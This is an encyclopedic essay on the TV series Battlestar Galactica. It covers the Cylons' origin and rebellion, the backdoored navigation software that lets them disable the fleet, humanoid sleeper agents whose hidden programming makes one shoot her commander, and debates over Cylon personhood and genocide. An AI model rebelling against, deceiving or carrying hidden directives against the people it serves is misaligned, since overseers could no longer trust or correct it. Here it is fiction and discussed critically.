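# Battlestar Galactica (2004–2009) and humanity's war with the Cylons it created

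## Who made the Cylons, and how does the war begin?

*Battlestar Galactica* is an American science fiction television series about the survivors of a war between humanity and the machines it built. Ronald D. Moore, who had written for several *Star Trek* series, and the producer David Eick remade it from Glen A. Larson's 1978 series of the same name. It opened with a miniseries on the Sci Fi Channel on 8 and 9 December 2003, ran for four seasons and ended on 20 March 2009. The story begins in a distant star system where people live on twelve planets, the Twelve Colonies. The Cylons, robots that once served them, have been silent for the forty years since an armistice. The Cylons return, kill nearly everyone in a nuclear attack and chase the survivors across space. One old warship, Galactica, guards the refugees as they look for a legendary planet called Earth.

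Larson's version has much the same outline, but an extinct race of reptiles, rather than humans, built its robot Cylons. The Cylons won a thousand-year war with a false offer of peace. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Battlestar Galactica* entry complains that every politician who seeks peace in the 1978 pilot film is a self-deluded weakling. Moore kept the surprise attack and the flight but dropped the false peace offer. In remarks that Battlestar Wiki's *Miniseries, Night 1* reproduces, he called it "a bit silly" that the Colonials would gather their whole fleet in one place as soon as the enemy offered peace.

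The bigger change is that humans built the Cylons in the remake. Its characters therefore have to ask what they themselves did to bring on the war, a question the characters in the 1978 series had no reason to ask.

### From mining robots to an armistice

According to Moore's *Series Bible*, a guide for the show's writers dated 17 December 2003, the Cylons begin as simple robots. Their makers give them increasingly powerful artificial intelligence, use them for dangerous work such as mining, and then enlist them as soldiers. The colonies are separate nations at this point, with a long history of fighting one another. As the machines get faster and stronger, they also get smarter and more independent. Eventually they become self-aware and rebel.

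Moore gives the Cylons' self-awareness as the only cause of the revolt, with no faulty instruction or villain behind it. By the time the Cylons could object to their work, humans had already made them into an army. The prequel series *Caprica* (2010) later introduced an inventor, Daniel Graystone. According to Battlestar Wiki, he got his robot to work only by copying a reduced version of an existing artificial intelligence into it.

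The first Cylon War lasts about ten years. Each side comes to believe that it can survive only by wiping out the other, and the twelve colonies unite for the first time to fight. The war ends in an armistice under which the Cylons leave to find a world of their own. The two sides are supposed to keep in touch at Armistice Station, an unmanned outpost in deep space where a Colonial officer goes to meet a Cylon counterpart. In Moore's series bible, the Cylons exchange a few early messages and then stop coming, but according to Battlestar Wiki, they never sent anyone. Either way, no human sees a Cylon for forty years. Moore's bible doesn't explain why the Cylons agreed to stop fighting when neither side was clearly losing, and the writers didn't answer that until the last season.

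### Ships with no master computer

During the war the Cylons learned to break into Colonial computers. One networked computer can spread a virus to others or give an intruder control of a whole system, so the Colonials abandoned networking, which Moore defines for his writers as the ability of computers to share data and communicate with each other. They lost the internet, wireless communications and satellite imagery as a result. Later the Cylons found ways to interfere with microprocessors themselves, and the Colonials had to give up microwave ovens and mobile phones too.

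The battlestar was designed to work within these limits. It is roughly an aircraft carrier in space, with separate computers no more advanced than an Apple II and fighters that human pilots fly by hand. Moore insists that no Colonial ship has a "master computer". He suggests that writers imagine any piece of equipment without its ability to communicate with any other, then ask how people would get the job done. Aboard Galactica, crews of enlisted sailors throw switches and rely on long spoken checklists and paper printouts. The ship can travel faster than light, but it takes many people to make it do so.

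Isolation of this kind stops damage from spreading, though it doesn't make any single computer safe. It also makes work slower and more laborious, which people will accept while they are frightened but may begin to resent when they are not.

### Baltar and the attack

After the armistice the Colonies made research into artificial intelligence illegal, according to Battlestar Wiki. Gaius Baltar, the scientist at the centre of the disaster, grew up after the war and has no memory of it. In Moore's character sketch, he regards the restrictions as a waste of time. He thinks that if the Cylons can get into Colonial computers, the answer is to build better computers. For years few people agree with him, but as memories fade, the limits on computer research loosen, and the Defence Ministry asks him to help put computer systems back into the fleet. Baltar also wants to create a true artificial intelligence,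 carefully controlled and serving him alone, that could help solve humanity's great problems.

A woman now approaches him, claiming to represent a company interested in defence contracts. Their affair lasts almost two years. She brings him ideas, which he presents to the ministry as his own, and encourages him to push the ministry to network its systems more than it had been ready to. In return he gives her access to classified defence systems. In the miniseries, together they produce the Command Navigation Program, software for warships and fighters across the fleet, in which she hides a backdoor. On the morning of the attack, she tells him she is a Cylon, Number Six.

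Baltar did not know that he was helping the Cylons, though he knew that the arrangement was probably illegal. The old rules protected well against machines breaking into other machines, but not against an official expert who argued for relaxing them and shared his access with a lover.

The Cylons destroy Armistice Station and then bomb the colonies. Near the planet Caprica, just two Cylon fighters use the backdoor to shut down a whole squadron of the newest Colonial fighters, then destroy it with missiles. Elsewhere, a battlestar loses all power before the Cylons destroy it. According to Battlestar Wiki, a quarter of the fleet's 120 battlestars are gone by the time Galactica's best pilot gets her first briefing.

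Galactica is in the middle of its retirement ceremony and about to become a museum. Its commander, William Adama, has never allowed a network aboard. The day before, he refused one to Laura Roslin, the education secretary, who wanted it for students visiting the museum. Galactica had received Baltar's program, like every other ship, but the program needed a network to run. Battlestar Wiki's *Colonial Computer History* adds that the crew had never loaded it into a computer. The fighters left on board are antiques from the first war, and the Cylons cannot switch them off from a distance.

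Galactica still has no ammunition, and a nuclear missile hits it. The executive officer, Saul Tigh, opens burning compartments to space to save the rest of the crew, killing 85 people. The ship escapes to a munitions depot at Ragnar. Roslin, forty-third in line for the presidency, is the most senior official left alive, and she takes the oath aboard a passenger transport. She gathers what civilian ships she can, then has to abandon those that cannot travel faster than light. The others join Galactica, which holds off the Cylons while they escape.

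Moore's bible and Battlestar Wiki both give a round figure of 50,000 survivors at the start of the journey, out of a population of several billion. The title sequence of the weekly series displays a running count, which stands at 39,556 by February 2009.

Adama's ban on networking computers is a good rule, but in some emergencies keeping it would be fatal. At the start of the second season, Galactica loses track of the civilian fleet, and its separate computers would need twelve hours to work out where the ships have gone. An officer links four of the computers and has the answer in ten minutes. He also puts up software barriers, but a Cylon virus breaks through the last one just as he pulls the connection. The virus survives in the ship's systems for weeks and becomes able to vent the air or turn the guns on the fleet. The crew remove it by erasing their hard drives and restoring old copies,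 while a captured humanoid Cylon who has changed sides sends a version of the virus back at the attacking fighters.

### Bodies that pass for human

Viewers of the 1978 series knew the Cylons as metal soldiers called Centurions. The remake keeps them and adds Cylons whose bodies pass for human. These come in twelve models, most of which have many copies. The miniseries shows four: Number Six; Leoben Conoy, an arms dealer; Aaron Doral, a public relations man; and Sharon Valerii, a Number Eight who is one of Galactica's pilots.

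A humanoid Cylon can die of the same injuries as a person. When it dies, its mind travels as data to an empty body of the same model, which wakes with the dead copy's memories. This process, called resurrection, takes a great deal of equipment. Moore pictured very fast networks always ready to receive an emergency transfer from anywhere, with spare bodies waiting. In later seasons the bodies are kept on ships controlled by a central Hub, and a Cylon who dies out of range of those ships dies permanently. Moore reasoned in the series bible that a society willing to build all this must prize life very highly, perhaps more than humans do, and must have "an almost pathological fear of true, final, mortal death".

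Some of the hidden agents don't know they are Cylons. Sharon falsely remembers a childhood in a mining settlement called Troy. In the series bible, she boards a transport leaving Troy knowing her mission, then goes to sleep. By the time she wakes, a cover program has taken over and she believes she is human. An explosion has meanwhile killed the settlement's 200,000 people, so nobody can check her story. The refugees soon learn that Cylons can look human, but they know only a few of the faces, so any breakdown or unexplained death aboard may be sabotage. The opening titles, which *You are a Toaster* prints in full, add the threat that the Cylons "have a plan."

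Moore explained in 2003 that the Cylons had chosen their human bodies. Just as people believe that God made them in his image, he wrote, "the Cylons molded themselves into the likeness of their own creator". The Cylons thought humanity was deeply flawed but still found parts of it worth keeping.

"No Exit", a February 2009 episode, credits others. Thousands of years before the story starts, people on Kobol, humanity's first world, made artificial humans, whom later generations remembered as a lost "Thirteenth Tribe". The Tribe settled on a planet called Earth, began to have children in the ordinary way and forgot how resurrection worked. Then they built mechanical servants, who destroyed them in a nuclear war. Five researchers had rediscovered resurrection in time, so after dying with everyone else they woke in new bodies aboard a ship in orbit. According to Slant Magazine's summary, these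 Final Five set out to warn the Twelve Colonies that making artificial life could only end badly. They had no faster-than-light drive, so they travelled at close to the speed of light, and little time passed for them while centuries went by outside.

The Five arrived too late, in the middle of the first Cylon War. The Centurions were already trying to create living bodies but had produced nothing that could survive on its own. Cultural Learnings' *Battlestar Galactica* (2009), a recap of the episode, describes the bargain that led to the armistice, in which the Five would teach the Centurions to make humanoid models if the Centurions called off the war. The Five built eight models, starting with Number One, whom they named John and the crew know as Cavil. Cavil resented them for making him too human. He destroyed the Number Seven line out of jealousy, suffocated the Five, wiped the memories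 from their new bodies and hid them among the people he intended to kill.

The writers arrived at this history late and partly by accident. In his commentary on "No Exit", transcribed in Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:No Exit*, Moore explains that they had numbered Sharon's model Eight before anyone thought of the Final Five. That implied thirteen models, but the show had promised twelve. They solved this by making Number Seven a murdered model, which also gave Cavil a Cain and Abel story. "No Exit" is the canonical on-screen account. In it, the Centurions no longer invent their own successors, but the Five descend from machines that humans made, so the responsibility still goes back to people.

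### "They are not the Borg"

The old telephones and paper maps also suited the kind of television Moore wanted to make. He told Multichannel News, for *The Hit That Zaps Sci-Fi Cliches*, that at Eick's suggestion he had written a manifesto to help sell the miniseries. In it he called his approach "naturalistic science fiction", and the series bible sets out the same approach. The camera is hand-held, as if a documentary crew had come aboard. Space is silent, damage from one week is still there the next, and there are no time machines or rubber-faced aliens. Colonial society deliberately resembles present-day America. Moore said in the interview that switches and paper mean the characters have to think for themselves instead of leaving the work to technology.

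io9's *The original Battlestar Galactica series bible is Ron Moore's rebuke to Star Trek* reads the document as an attack on his former employer, and the rule for the Cylons fits that reading. "They are not the Borg", he tells the writers, twice. The Borg are *Star Trek*'s cyborgs, who share one collective mind. Moore's Cylons have a link with one another that humans cannot imagine, but each of them is an individual, and he wanted them to have art, music and codes of conduct. He also forbade planet-destroying weapons and any "better" Cylon that gives up the human form. A hive mind would have been simpler to write and simpler to hate. With individuals the writers could have Cylons disagree, fall in love and change sides, and so raise the question of whether they are persons.

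### The four seasons in outline

In the first season, the Cylons pursue the fleet. Baltar, whose guilt is still secret, becomes a trusted adviser. On ruined Caprica, a stranded officer, Karl Agathon, falls in love with a second Number Eight, who he thinks is Sharon. Aboard Galactica, the original Sharon's hidden programming takes over and she shoots Adama, who survives. In the second season, the fleet meets another surviving battlestar, the Pegasus, and Agathon's Number Eight gives birth to a half-human child. Baltar wins the presidency by promising to settle on a bleak planet, New Caprica, and the Cylons find it a year later.

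The third season opens under Cylon occupation and follows the human resistance and escape. At its end, four people in the fleet, including Tigh, discover that they belong to the Final Five. In the fourth season, the Cylons' living fighter craft sense the Five in the fleet and refuse to attack it. Cavil's side wants to lobotomise the fighters to make them obey, and the Cylons fall into civil war. The rebels ally with the humans, and together they destroy the Hub, making death permanent for every Cylon. The allies reach Earth and find a radioactive ruin left by the Thirteenth Tribe. After a mutiny and a last battle with Cavil, they find a habitable planet, name it Earth too, and settle there without their machines.

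## Does the series treat the Cylons as persons?

In Solove, Hoffman and Desai's *Battlestar Galactica Interview*, conducted before the fourth season, Moore told the three law professors that the Cylons were mostly a faceless enemy in the miniseries, but that the writers came to treat them as human in all but name as the series went on. "The Cylons say they have souls," he said. "Can we say they don't?" He and Eick had talked about what makes someone a person since they decided that Cylons would look human.

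Moore had been less sure in the series bible, where he asked how Number Six could judge whether she loves Baltar or feels only "a digital copy" of love, and then how any of us could know. Because people can't look into each other's minds, they believe in each other's feelings based on what others say and do, and Number Six offers the same kind of evidence.

In Eberl's essay collection *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy* (2008), Robert Arp and Tracie Mahaffey use "person" for anyone, human or not, who has rights and responsibilities. They point out that societies have at times denied that status to women, children and slaves. On their definition, a person must be able to reason, have mental states such as beliefs and emotions, use language, form relationships with other persons, and be morally responsible for actions they could have chosen not to take.

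They find plenty of evidence for the first four. They think language has to express a mind. A bee's dance tells other bees where the pollen is, but as far as we know it expresses no hope or regret. One of their examples is a conversation between a captured Number Six and Baltar's lawyer, who asks whether her love hurts as much as his. She says yes. Roslin, watching from another room, says she feels as if part of their world has just fallen down.

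A good enough imitation would also say yes, so none of this rules out the digital copy. But we can't rule out that our neighbours are imitations either. If the Cylons are persons, they can also be guilty in a way that a missile can't, and they murdered billions of people.

### One model, two women

The series explores this question most fully through two copies of Number Eight. Boomer, the pilot Sharon Valerii, has false memories of a childhood, but her service aboard Galactica and her love affair with its deck chief, Galen Tyrol, are real. She begins to suspect that she is a Cylon and demands that Baltar test her blood. The test confirms it, but Baltar is afraid of what will happen if he tells her, so he says she is human. After she shoots Adama, a crew member kills her in revenge. She wakes in a new body on Caprica, among Cylons, and still doesn't want to be one of them.

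The Cylons made the other Eight to impersonate Boomer, win the love of the stranded officer Karl "Helo" Agathon, and have a child with him, because the humanoid Cylons have failed to have children with each other. She has Boomer's memories up to the moment Boomer left Helo behind on Caprica. When her superiors tell her to keep him in a house they have prepared or else kill him, she runs away with him. Much later the pilots give her the call sign Athena, after she explains that "Boomer" is somebody else.

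Athena tells Helo that being with his crewmates feels like being back in the fleet. When he reminds her that she was never in it, she says she knows, but she remembers all of it, including the day she got her pilot's wings. She tells Adama that she is "a different Sharon", that she has no hidden programs, and that she makes her own choices.

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that memory makes someone the same person over time. That works well enough while only one person has each memory, but once memories can be copied, having them no longer settles who someone is. Boomer and Athena both remember getting Boomer's pilot's wings, but only Boomer was there. They can't both be the person who got them, since they can stand in the same room and argue.

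Resurrection complicates this further, because Boomer's new body receives her memories as data, just as Athena's did. When Boomer wakes on Caprica, everyone still takes her for the woman who died. The main difference from Athena seems to be that the old Boomer was dead, so nobody else had a claim to be her. If the Cylons had woken the new body while the old Boomer was alive, it would have been another copy with her memories, like Athena.

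The two women's later actions matter more in the story than the memories they started with. Athena marries Helo and becomes a Colonial officer. Boomer argues for peace with the humans, then gives up on it, joins Cavil and abducts Athena's daughter, Hera, for him. They have the same kind of body and remember the same early career, so body and memory can't explain why one is loyal and the other isn't.

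Their histories also bear on Arp and Mahaffey's last requirement, moral responsibility. It would be unfair to blame Athena for the shooting, which she neither did nor remembers. It is hard to blame Boomer much either, because she didn't know what her programming would make her do, but Boomer does know what she is doing when she abducts Hera.

Copying may also make a life seem less valuable. *Someone to Watch Over Me*, a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggests that the Cylons may be more willing to execute an Eight because so many others exist. Athena and Boomer are a good argument against that attitude, since another Eight could have Athena's body and perhaps her memories but wouldn't be Hera's mother.

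### Adama's conversations

At first Adama distinguishes firmly between "us" and "them". He stops seeing Athena as one of "them" during the year most of the humans spend on New Caprica, when she is in a cell aboard Galactica and he has little to do. Moore told Solove and colleagues that Adama used to go down and sit with her. He couldn't work out what she was, but he found himself confessing things to her and listening to her answers, and at some point he stopped thinking of her as a machine. Nearly all of this happens off camera, which Moore admitted was "a bit of a cheat".

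Adama's change of mind is still believable, as he comes to accept Athena without finding a test for souls or losing an argument. But he can only accept one Cylon at a time. Moore thought that Adama, if asked, would probably say that Athena was different. Saying the same of the Cylons as a nation would make him doubt that his cause was righteous.

### A prayer for Leoben

In the first-season episode "Flesh and Bone", marines capture a copy of Leoben on a civilian ship. Adama wants him destroyed, but Roslin insists on having him questioned first. Kara Thrace, the pilot known as Starbuck, conducts the interrogation. Leoben tells her that he has hidden a nuclear warhead in the fleet and that it will go off in under nine hours.

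Starbuck notices that Leoben, her Cylon prisoner, is sweating, and marvels at the trouble the Cylons took to imitate people. She has guards beat him, then holds his head under water for longer and longer. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Flesh and Bone*, he breaks his chains at one point and pins her to the wall, but doesn't kill her, though he could. She tells him that switching off his pain would make him feel better but show that he is a machine, because human beings have no choice but to suffer.

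Botelho (2017), in *I Am Also a Person*, points out that Starbuck tells herself Leoben's pain isn't real, yet counts on it to make him talk. If he could turn it off, hurting him would be pointless.

Roslin stops the torture, and Leoben admits there is no bomb. He then whispers to her that Adama is a Cylon, and she has Leoben thrown out of an airlock over Starbuck's objection. Back on Galactica, Starbuck tells her gods that she doesn't know whether he had a soul, and asks them to take care of it if he did.

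Starbuck was certain that Leoben wasn't a person, and by the time she becomes unsure, he is dead. If her doubt is reason enough to pray for him, it was also a reason not to torture him. In remarks reproduced on Battlestar Wiki, Toni Graphia, who wrote the episode, said she wanted to show how people dehumanise an enemy and to give Starbuck some doubt about Leoben's nature.

The same page quotes Eick on a dispute with the network, which thought early drafts of the torture scenes were too extreme. The producers asked why anyone should mind, since Leoben wasn't a person. They wanted the scenes to trouble the audience in the same way they troubled the network.

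### Cylons with second thoughts

The second-season episode "Downloaded" shows life among the Cylons. Boomer and Caprica Six, the copy of Number Six who seduced Baltar, have died and woken on Caprica as heroes of the war. Neither is happy about it. Boomer clings to her human life, and Caprica Six sees visions of Baltar. If they can't adjust, the other Cylons may "box" them, which means storing their memories without letting them wake.

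A copy of Number Three, known as D'Anna, asks Caprica Six to help Boomer settle in. Instead, Caprica Six and Boomer agree that the attack on the colonies was a sin. A resistance bomb then traps all three Cylons in a parking garage with a human fighter, Samuel Anders. D'Anna tries to kill him, so Caprica Six kills D'Anna, and she and Boomer let Anders go. They know D'Anna will wake up elsewhere and report them, but her death gives them some time, which they decide to use to change other Cylons' minds.

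The series treats the Cylons as persons, at least in part. By the third season, Caprica Six says that most Cylons think the slaughter was a mistake, which Arp and Mahaffey count as evidence of regret. Regret is good evidence that someone is a person, but it doesn't guarantee better behaviour. The Cylons then decide to live with the humans on New Caprica without asking them, and when the humans resist, Cavil proposes public executions.

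The humans behave badly in "Downloaded" too. Athena gives birth to Hera, and Roslin, who doesn't want a Cylon to raise the child, has the doctor fake the baby's death and gives Hera to another woman. Helo scatters what he believes are his daughter's ashes.

Individuals have little place in the Cylons' own politics either. Moore told Solove and colleagues that the Cylons have no leaders or legislature. The models are equal, and at first they always reach agreement, though the Cavils object to some things before going along with the majority. On New Caprica the Sixes and Eights form a bloc in favour of treating the humans differently, and the Cylons argue openly for the first time.

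The Cylons treat all copies of a model as if they want the same thing. When one D'Anna defies the others to learn the identities of the Final Five, they box her whole model, so every Three is punished for what one of them did. In the fourth season the models deadlock over lobotomising the fighters, and Boomer breaks with the other Eights to side with Cavil, helping to take away the fighters' freedom. Moore described the change as the models first becoming independent of each other, and then the copies within a model doing the same.

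### The plan to kill them all

The hardest test comes in the third season. In "Torn", a Cylon ship picks up an ancient beacon carrying a virus that kills Cylons but doesn't harm humans. In the next episode, "A Measure of Salvation", Adama's son Lee leads a party aboard and brings back five dying prisoners. Galactica's doctor can keep them alive with regular injections but can't cure them. Athena is immune because she developed antibodies while pregnant with Hera.

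Lee realizes that the infected prisoners could be used as a weapon. If the crew kill them near a resurrection ship, the infection will travel with their minds and spread, perhaps to every Cylon. He argues that Cylons aren't human and that the fleet should get rid of them for good. Helo calls the plan a crime against humanity that would make the humans no better than their enemy. He says that his wife, a Cylon, has repeatedly risked her life for the fleet, and that there may be others like her.

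According to Moore's commentary on *A Measure of Salvation*, the writers had the same argument among themselves. Some thought the Colonials would be fools not to use the virus against an enemy that had nearly wiped them out and was still chasing them, and that moral questions are pointless if nobody survives to discuss them. Others asked what the humans would become if they answered genocide with genocide. Moore saw no clear answer, but he thought it depended partly on what the Cylons are: "If they're a race of people, it's genocide."

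Roslin gives the order. Moore said in the law professors' interview that she has to believe the Cylons are just machines to contemplate the plan (the transcript wrongly places it in "Torn"). The argument from survival doesn't strictly depend on that belief, since people also claim a right to kill other people in self-defence. But giving the order would be much harder while thinking about Athena's daughter. Roslin seems to hold the belief because of what she has to do, and that isn't a good reason to think it's true.

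Adama has deep misgivings and says the act would be "a stain on our shield". Moore took the phrase from the film director John Ford, who had used it to describe the treatment of American Indians. Adama also points out that he needs a presidential order to use a biological weapon. Roslin accuses him of shifting responsibility to her, and he admits it.

Athena won't stop the plan to wipe out the Cylons. She has sworn an oath as an officer, and she will keep it even if it leaves her the last Cylon in the universe. She asks whether a human being could do that. Moore explains that she is proving she is a person. It is a terrible way to have to prove it, and no human officer has to pass a similar test. In an early version, Athena secretly shot the prisoners, but Moore didn't want her to betray the uniform she had just put on, so he had Helo kill them instead.

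Helo sabotages the air supply to the cell. When Lee comes to shoot the prisoners, they have already suffocated, too far away to download into new bodies, so the plan fails. Adama suspects who did it and doesn't investigate.

Jason Blahuta, in another chapter of Eberl's collection, objects that Helo condemns genocide and then kills five persons without asking them. One of them, a copy of the model called Simon, had traded information for treatment, so he, at least, wanted to live. Blahuta would have preferred Helo to suggest keeping the virus as a deterrent and warning the Cylons that the fleet would use it if they attacked again.

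In Helo's defence, he had very little time, and Lee was about to shoot the prisoners anyway. But the objection is a good one, because Helo argues hardest that Cylons are persons, yet never finds out what these five want. Blahuta's alternative would at least have treated them as people who can listen to a threat and make a decision. Even the music doesn't make Helo a simple hero. In *Themes of Battlestar Galactica, Pt II*, the show's composer, Bear McCreary, explains that he brought back a theme from Helo's time on the run to give the character some darkness and menace.

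### Cylons without faces

In all these cases, the Cylon looks human and is played by a good actor. Viewers would flinch at Leoben's screams even if the script made it explicit that he felt nothing, so their sympathy, though natural, is weak evidence.

Botelho has a partial answer. She thinks Leoben's suffering body makes both Starbuck and the viewer recognise him, but also that living in a body that feels, desires and hurts gives the Cylons an inner life much like a human one. She contrasts them with Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina* (2015), who wins a man's sympathy, uses it to escape and leaves him to die. Ava may be conscious, but she doesn't return his feelings. The Cylons are easier to accept because so many of them want what humans want.

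That answer barely covers the Centurions, who have metal bodies and almost no facial features. The first of them rebelled and later bargained for peace, which is better evidence of reason and belief than many of the human characters require. Yet the humanoid Cylons fit later Centurions with inhibitors that stop them from thinking freely, and use them as guards and soldiers. In "No Exit", Ellen Tigh, one of the Final Five, wakes screaming in a new body while the Centurion beside her does nothing. Once she calms down, she asks it to help her out of the tank and gently tells it that it can do that much.

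Cavil says he wants justice for the Centurions whom humans enslaved. Battlestar Wiki's *No Exit* calls this ironic, because he is the person most likely to have ordered the inhibitors. The Five had set out to tell people to treat thinking machines well, so it is hard to imagine that the inhibitors were their idea. *No Exit Notes*, another commentary on the episode, raises the same suspicion and adds that Cavil is the most afraid of anyone removing them.

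In the fourth season Natalie, a Number Six who leads the opposition to Cavil, demands that he stop lobotomising the fighters. She then reveals that she has given the Centurions back their free will, and they shoot Cavil and the other Cylons in the room. The scene is satisfying, but she frees the Centurions during a quarrel, when she needs their guns. In the finale, the Centurions' allies let them leave. No Centurion ever has a conversation like the ones that changed Adama's mind, so viewers learn almost nothing about what the Centurions want.

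### Cavil's complaint

Cavil has a human body and hates it. In the episode "No Exit", he complains to Ellen, who helped to design him, that he watched a star explode and could see it only with human eyes. In the speech, which Scarlato (2009) prints in *No Exit*, he says he wants to see gamma rays, hear X-rays and smell dark matter, and that he can't even describe what he is missing because he has to use spoken words. Ellen replies that she and his other designers gave him free will, creativity, compassion and love.

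Moore kept the Cylons in human form because he thought it was essential to what they are. Cavil, who is stuck with that form, reasonably objects to it. A being can reason, suffer and make choices without wanting to be human, and Arp and Mahaffey's definition of a person doesn't require human eyes. Scarlato, who favours using technology to extend human abilities, partly sympathises with Cavil. But he finds it tragic that Cavil chose the wrong traits to remove, getting rid of his need for sleep while keeping his desire for revenge.

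Ellen makes the same point to Cavil. She asks why he spends so much time on vengeance and murder if human traits have poisoned him. Cavil answers that if he is flawed, she made him that way. He has a point about the design, but he also murdered his makers and helped kill billions of people. Other Cylons with the same makers came to regret the war. The writers made Cavil's argument easy to dismiss by giving it to their chief villain. The series does far more to help viewers accept Cylons who want to be like humans than to help them accept one who doesn't.

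Once the Hub is gone, Cavil begs Ellen to rebuild resurrection because he expects his people to die out. She tells him she knows only part of the method and would need the rest of the Five. He thinks she is refusing out of spite and threatens to open her skull to get the knowledge. Later he wants Hera, the half-human child, because he sees her as the only hope left for his kind.

Botelho reads the Cylons' acceptance of death as the step that makes them what they had always wanted to be. That fits the rebels, who helped to destroy the Hub, better than it fits Cavil, who lost resurrection against his will. Accepting death also can't be what makes Cylons persons, since Athena loved, made promises and made choices while she could still come back. But losing resurrection does change what it means to kill one. In "Downloaded", D'Anna offers to kill Caprica Six, who has a broken leg, because she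 would soon wake up in a healthy body. By the last episode, when Athena kills Boomer for taking her daughter, Boomer has no new body to wake up in.

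## What do the Cylons' religion and "plan" have to do with the war on terror?

Most humanoid Cylons worship one God, while the Colonials pray to many, the Lords of Kobol. The Lords are named after the world where humanity began, and Moore compares them in the series bible to the gods of Greece and Rome. Belief varies by colony, and some are almost entirely secular, while Gemenon is a theocracy. Tyrol, Galactica's deck chief, grew up there as the son of a priest and an oracle, and joined the fleet to avoid becoming a priest.

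In Moore's account, the Cylons found religion by asking what any thinking being eventually asks: "Why am I here? Is this all that there is?" The literal answer to the first question is that humans built them to dig mines and later to fight wars, so they might understandably prefer to believe in a different creator.

The Cylons' God values love above everything else. Moore adds that "those who oppose love" and bring evil into God's creation must be destroyed. But the believers have to decide for themselves who opposes love. People who built a race of slaves and then tried to wipe them out seem to fit that description. The Cylons also condemn those people's children and grandchildren, most of whom had never seen a Cylon.

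Cavil, the Cylon who leads the attack, doesn't believe in any god. In the second season he hides in the fleet as a priest of the Colonial gods, and when Tyrol comes to him for help, he says that prayer gets you "exactly nothing". Andréolle (2013), in *Echoes of the "War on Terror" and Post 9-11 Culture*, describes him as a godless manipulator and his fellow Cylons as weakened by their blind faith. If that's right, religion better explains why the other Cylons went along with the killing than why Cavil wanted it.

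### A bomb on a train

In the prequel *Caprica*, the Cylons' faith comes from humans. About sixty years before the attack, most people in the colonies worship many gods and a minority believe in one. Sister Clarice, who runs a school and pretends to be a follower of Athena, is one of the leaders of the Soldiers of the One, an underground monotheist group. The group blows up a train, killing Zoe, the teenage daughter of the robot-maker Daniel Graystone. Zoe was also a monotheist, and she had already made a digital copy of herself, which her father uses to get his first Cylon working.

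Lamarche, in *Monotheistic Ethics in Caprica* (2025), points out that the copy keeps Zoe's religious beliefs along with her personality. Lamarche reads this as a warning that artificial intelligence will inherit its developers' prejudices, and worries especially about the effect on queer people. A government that relied on such a system could treat those prejudices as objective truth, leaving the people it harmed with no one to argue with.

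It is reasonable to draw the warning about inheritance from Zoe's copy, but monotheism seems less central to it. The Colonials had many gods when they enslaved the Cylons, and Roslin worships the same gods while having prisoners thrown out of airlocks. Lamarche also says the target is institutions that use religion as an excuse, rather than faith itself. Cavil is a good example, since he exploits other people's beliefs without sharing them.

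*Caprica* also makes the Cylons' religion less their own, because the first Cylon gets its belief in God from a teenager instead of working out its beliefs for itself.

### "And they have a plan"

Viewers who heard that the Cylons had a plan tried to work out what it was. Perhaps Boomer's posting to Galactica, the seduction of Helo and the long pursuit of the fleet were all part of it.

The Cylons never had a plan. At a cast reunion in June 2017, Moore, who had been asked about the plan for fourteen years, explained that Eick had thought the line about it sounded cool and that they could figure out the details later. "There was no… plan," Moore said, in a remark that Gizmodo's *Battlestar Galactica's Ronald D. Moore Admits the Cylons Never Had a Plan* (2017) reprints from the *Los Angeles Times*.

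The series bible shows that Ronald D. Moore at least meant the Cylons to have a plan. He wrote that the attack was the first step in a "long-term strategy", that the Cylons might want the fleet to find Earth, and that they knew a secret about it. He didn't say what the secret was or what the strategy was for, and the writers hoped to work that out later.

They gave an answer after the series ended, in *The Plan*, a television film released in October 2009. Jane Espenson wrote it, and Edward James Olmos, who plays Adama, directed it. Moore had told the Los Angeles Times, in *'Battlestar Galactica' finale* (2009), that the film would retell events from the first couple of years from the Cylons' point of view.

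The plan turns out to be Cavil's. He wants to kill every human being to teach a lesson to the Final Five, the makers he resents. When some humans escape, he has to improvise. From Galactica's chapel he gives orders to the Cylon agents in the fleet, and most of them fail. Boomer, who is in love with Tyrol, deliberately botches the shooting of Adama. A Number Six tries to frame Baltar for treason with faked evidence, but a crew member exposes it. Cavil orders a copy of Simon to blow up the ship where he lives with his wife and child, and Simon kills himself instead. A second Cavil, living among resistance fighters on Caprica, comes to think the whole war was a mistake, and the two Cavils are still arguing when they end up in the same airlock.

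The A.V. Club's *Battlestar writers finally admit that the Cylons never had "a plan"* (2017) says that the film makes the Cylons as confused as the humans who made them. This weakens any reading of them as patient, superhuman strategists. Their attack on the colonies succeeded after years of careful infiltration, but much of what came afterwards looked like strategy only because viewers expected a plan from the opening titles. The people in the fleet make the same mistake when they suspect Cylon sabotage behind ordinary breakdowns.

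The film also improves some earlier episodes. Boomer's failure to kill Adama looked like bad luck in the first season, but the film makes it her own doing.

### After 11 September

The "war on terror" was the American government's name for its campaign after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. It came to include wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay and the torture of prisoners. The miniseries appeared a little over two years after the attacks. In it, the Cylons strike without warning on an ordinary morning. Some of them have been living quietly among their victims, and they believe that God is on their side.

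The 1978 series also opened with a surprise attack, so Moore didn't need to take the plot from the news. He said at the 2017 reunion that the old story of an apocalyptic attack had fitted world events. According to TV Tonight's *Battlestar Galactica cast reunite* (2017), he called the result "a post 9/11 piece".

Some of the imagery clearly recalls the September 11 attacks. Galactica's crew cover a corridor wall with photographs of the dead and missing, as New Yorkers did in 2001. Andréolle compares the blast that comes through Baltar's window, a shot repeated in the titles, to what people in the World Trade Center must have seen. She also sees a parallel between Roslin, who was forty-third in line for the presidency, and George W. Bush, the forty-third president, though this could easily be a coincidence.

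Moore compared Roslin with Bush in an interview after the third season, The A.V. Club's *Ronald D. Moore* (2007). He said he wanted to extend some sympathy to anyone who had to be president after such an attack. Bush had changed, for better or worse, and Roslin would too. In the series bible, Moore asks what the fleet's "version of the Patriot Act" will be, referring to the 2001 law that expanded American surveillance powers. He expected viewers to see Roslin, a former schoolteacher, as the dove and Adama, the military commander, as the hawk, so he planned the opposite. Roslin would clamp down on dissent and outlaw abortion, while Adama, a defence lawyer's son, would worry about civil liberties.

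He told Solove and colleagues that the early episodes also reflect how readily Americans did what their government asked in the first months after the attacks. In the first-season episode "Litmus", a tribunal hunting for Cylon collaborators gets badly out of hand. By the end of the third season, Baltar gets a proper trial for treason and the court acquits him. Like the country, the writers had moved from asking what the emergency required to asking whether the response had gone too far.

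### The prisoner on Pegasus

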